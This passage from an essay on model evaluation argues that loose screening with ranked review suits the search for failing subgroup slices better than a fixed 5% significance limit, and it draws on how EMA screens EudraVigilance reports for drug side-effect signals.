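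The argument is strongest when a flag leads only to a review. Tang and colleagues point out that formally declaring a violation can impose a substantial regulatory and organisational burden, so they use a stricter test for it than for screening.

There are good reasons to limit false alarms even in early warnings. Reviewers who spend time on false alarms have less time for real failures. If nine out of ten flags lead nowhere, reviewers may start to skim and miss the tenth. Needless fixes can also do harm, as when doctors withheld aspirin from women because of a false subgroup finding. They can also make a model worse. Adu Bonsu trained a second random forest that gave more weight to vulnerable groups, and its overall Brier score was about 5% worse. The study didn't establish that any subgroup benefited.

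To compare the consequences of these errors, suppose each of the 800 slices contains 500 of the 10,000 examples. Five slices have a real gap of five points, and the others have no gap. Reviewing a slice takes an hour. The developer could review every slice whose gap is significant at the 5% level without correction, the 20 slices with the smallest p-values, or only the slices whose gap is still significant after Bonferroni correction.

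| Slices reviewed | False alarms | Real failures found | Real failures missed | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All that pass a 5% test | 40 | 4.8 | 0.2 | 45 |
| The 20 with the smallest p-values | 15.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 20 |
| Those that pass Bonferroni | 0.05 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Reviewing the top 20 slices instead of only those that pass Bonferroni takes 18 more hours and finds 2.5 more failures, or about seven hours per extra failure. That is clearly worth it if the failures can injure people. Reviewing the rest of the 45 takes roughly 100 hours per extra failure, which may still be worth it, but the choice is less obvious.

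Now suppose reviewers mistakenly confirm one false alarm in ten, and each needless fix takes 200 hours. Each extra failure found in the top 20 then requires about 130 hours of work, and each one further down the list requires around 2,000. Most of that time now goes to acting on false alarms rather than reviewing them. The developer can avoid much of this work by testing a slice on new examples before changing the model.

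The numbers are invented, and a developer should replace them with local estimates. But the comparison shows why a fixed 5% limit is a poor default for screening. The right cut-off depends on how many real failures there are, how large they are, and what happens after a flag.

### How drug regulators look for side effects

Regulators face a similar choice when they look for side effects of drugs already on the market. Because they can't list every possible harm in advance, they screen loosely, rank what they find, and investigate the most worrying cases without waiting for a significant result in a confirmatory trial.

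In Europe, doctors, patients and companies send reports of suspected side effects to a database called EudraVigilance. Analysts search it for pairs of a drug and a medical event that appear together unusually often. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* calls this disproportionality analysis. A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

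ratio = share of the drug's reports that mention the event / share of other drugs' reports that mention it

If 4% of a drug's reports (20 of 500) mention liver failure, compared with 1% of reports about other drugs, the ratio is four. That is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that the drug damages the liver. Doctors may have prescribed it to people with liver disease, or news coverage may have prompted more reports.

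The European Medicines Agency (EMA) filters out most of the potential signals it reviews. According to its *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026), the database received nearly 1.8 million reports in 2025. EMA staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals in detail, some of them from other sources such as scientific papers. The agency's safety committee assessed 60 confirmed signals, of which EMA had validated 33 and national regulators 27. So roughly one in 36 of the potential signals that EMA staff reviewed reached the committee, and an assessment doesn't always lead to action. A test that kept false alarms to 5% would have discarded most of the 1,201 potential signals, and perhaps some of the 33.

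Loose screening still needs rules, because reviewers could otherwise pick out the patterns they already believe in. EMA guidance recommends using objective criteria, where possible, to choose which pairs to investigate. EMA has also evaluated whether its screening could have started investigations earlier and how much extra work it would have created. Developers could judge slice searches in the same way, by counting the real failures found per hour of review.

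Before searching for slices, a developer could set a loose cut-off and a review budget. They could then rank the slices by combining the pooled probability that a gap exceeds the tolerance, the number of people in the slice, and the harm that an error would do them. A reviewer would check each slice for wrong labels, near-duplicates and gaps caused by the metric. The developer would then run a strict test of the remaining slices on new examples, and make public claims only about those that pass.

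Even with better statistics, an empty list from this approach wouldn't show that a model is safe, particularly if the search had little power. In simulations by Repantis and colleagues, for instance, JANUS missed most 15-point gaps. Showing that a slice is acceptable requires a certificate of the kind Cherian and Candès provide, and small slices will seldom have enough data for one.

Drug regulators also have an advantage over a developer with a fixed test set, because they keep receiving new reports that can strengthen a weak signal. A developer can get the same benefit by collecting labelled examples after the model is in use, with extra ones from slices where the evidence is still inconclusive. The hospital with 100 pacemaker X-rays may have several hundred a year later. But if it checks the slice every month, its analysis has to allow for the added chance of a false alarm with each check.
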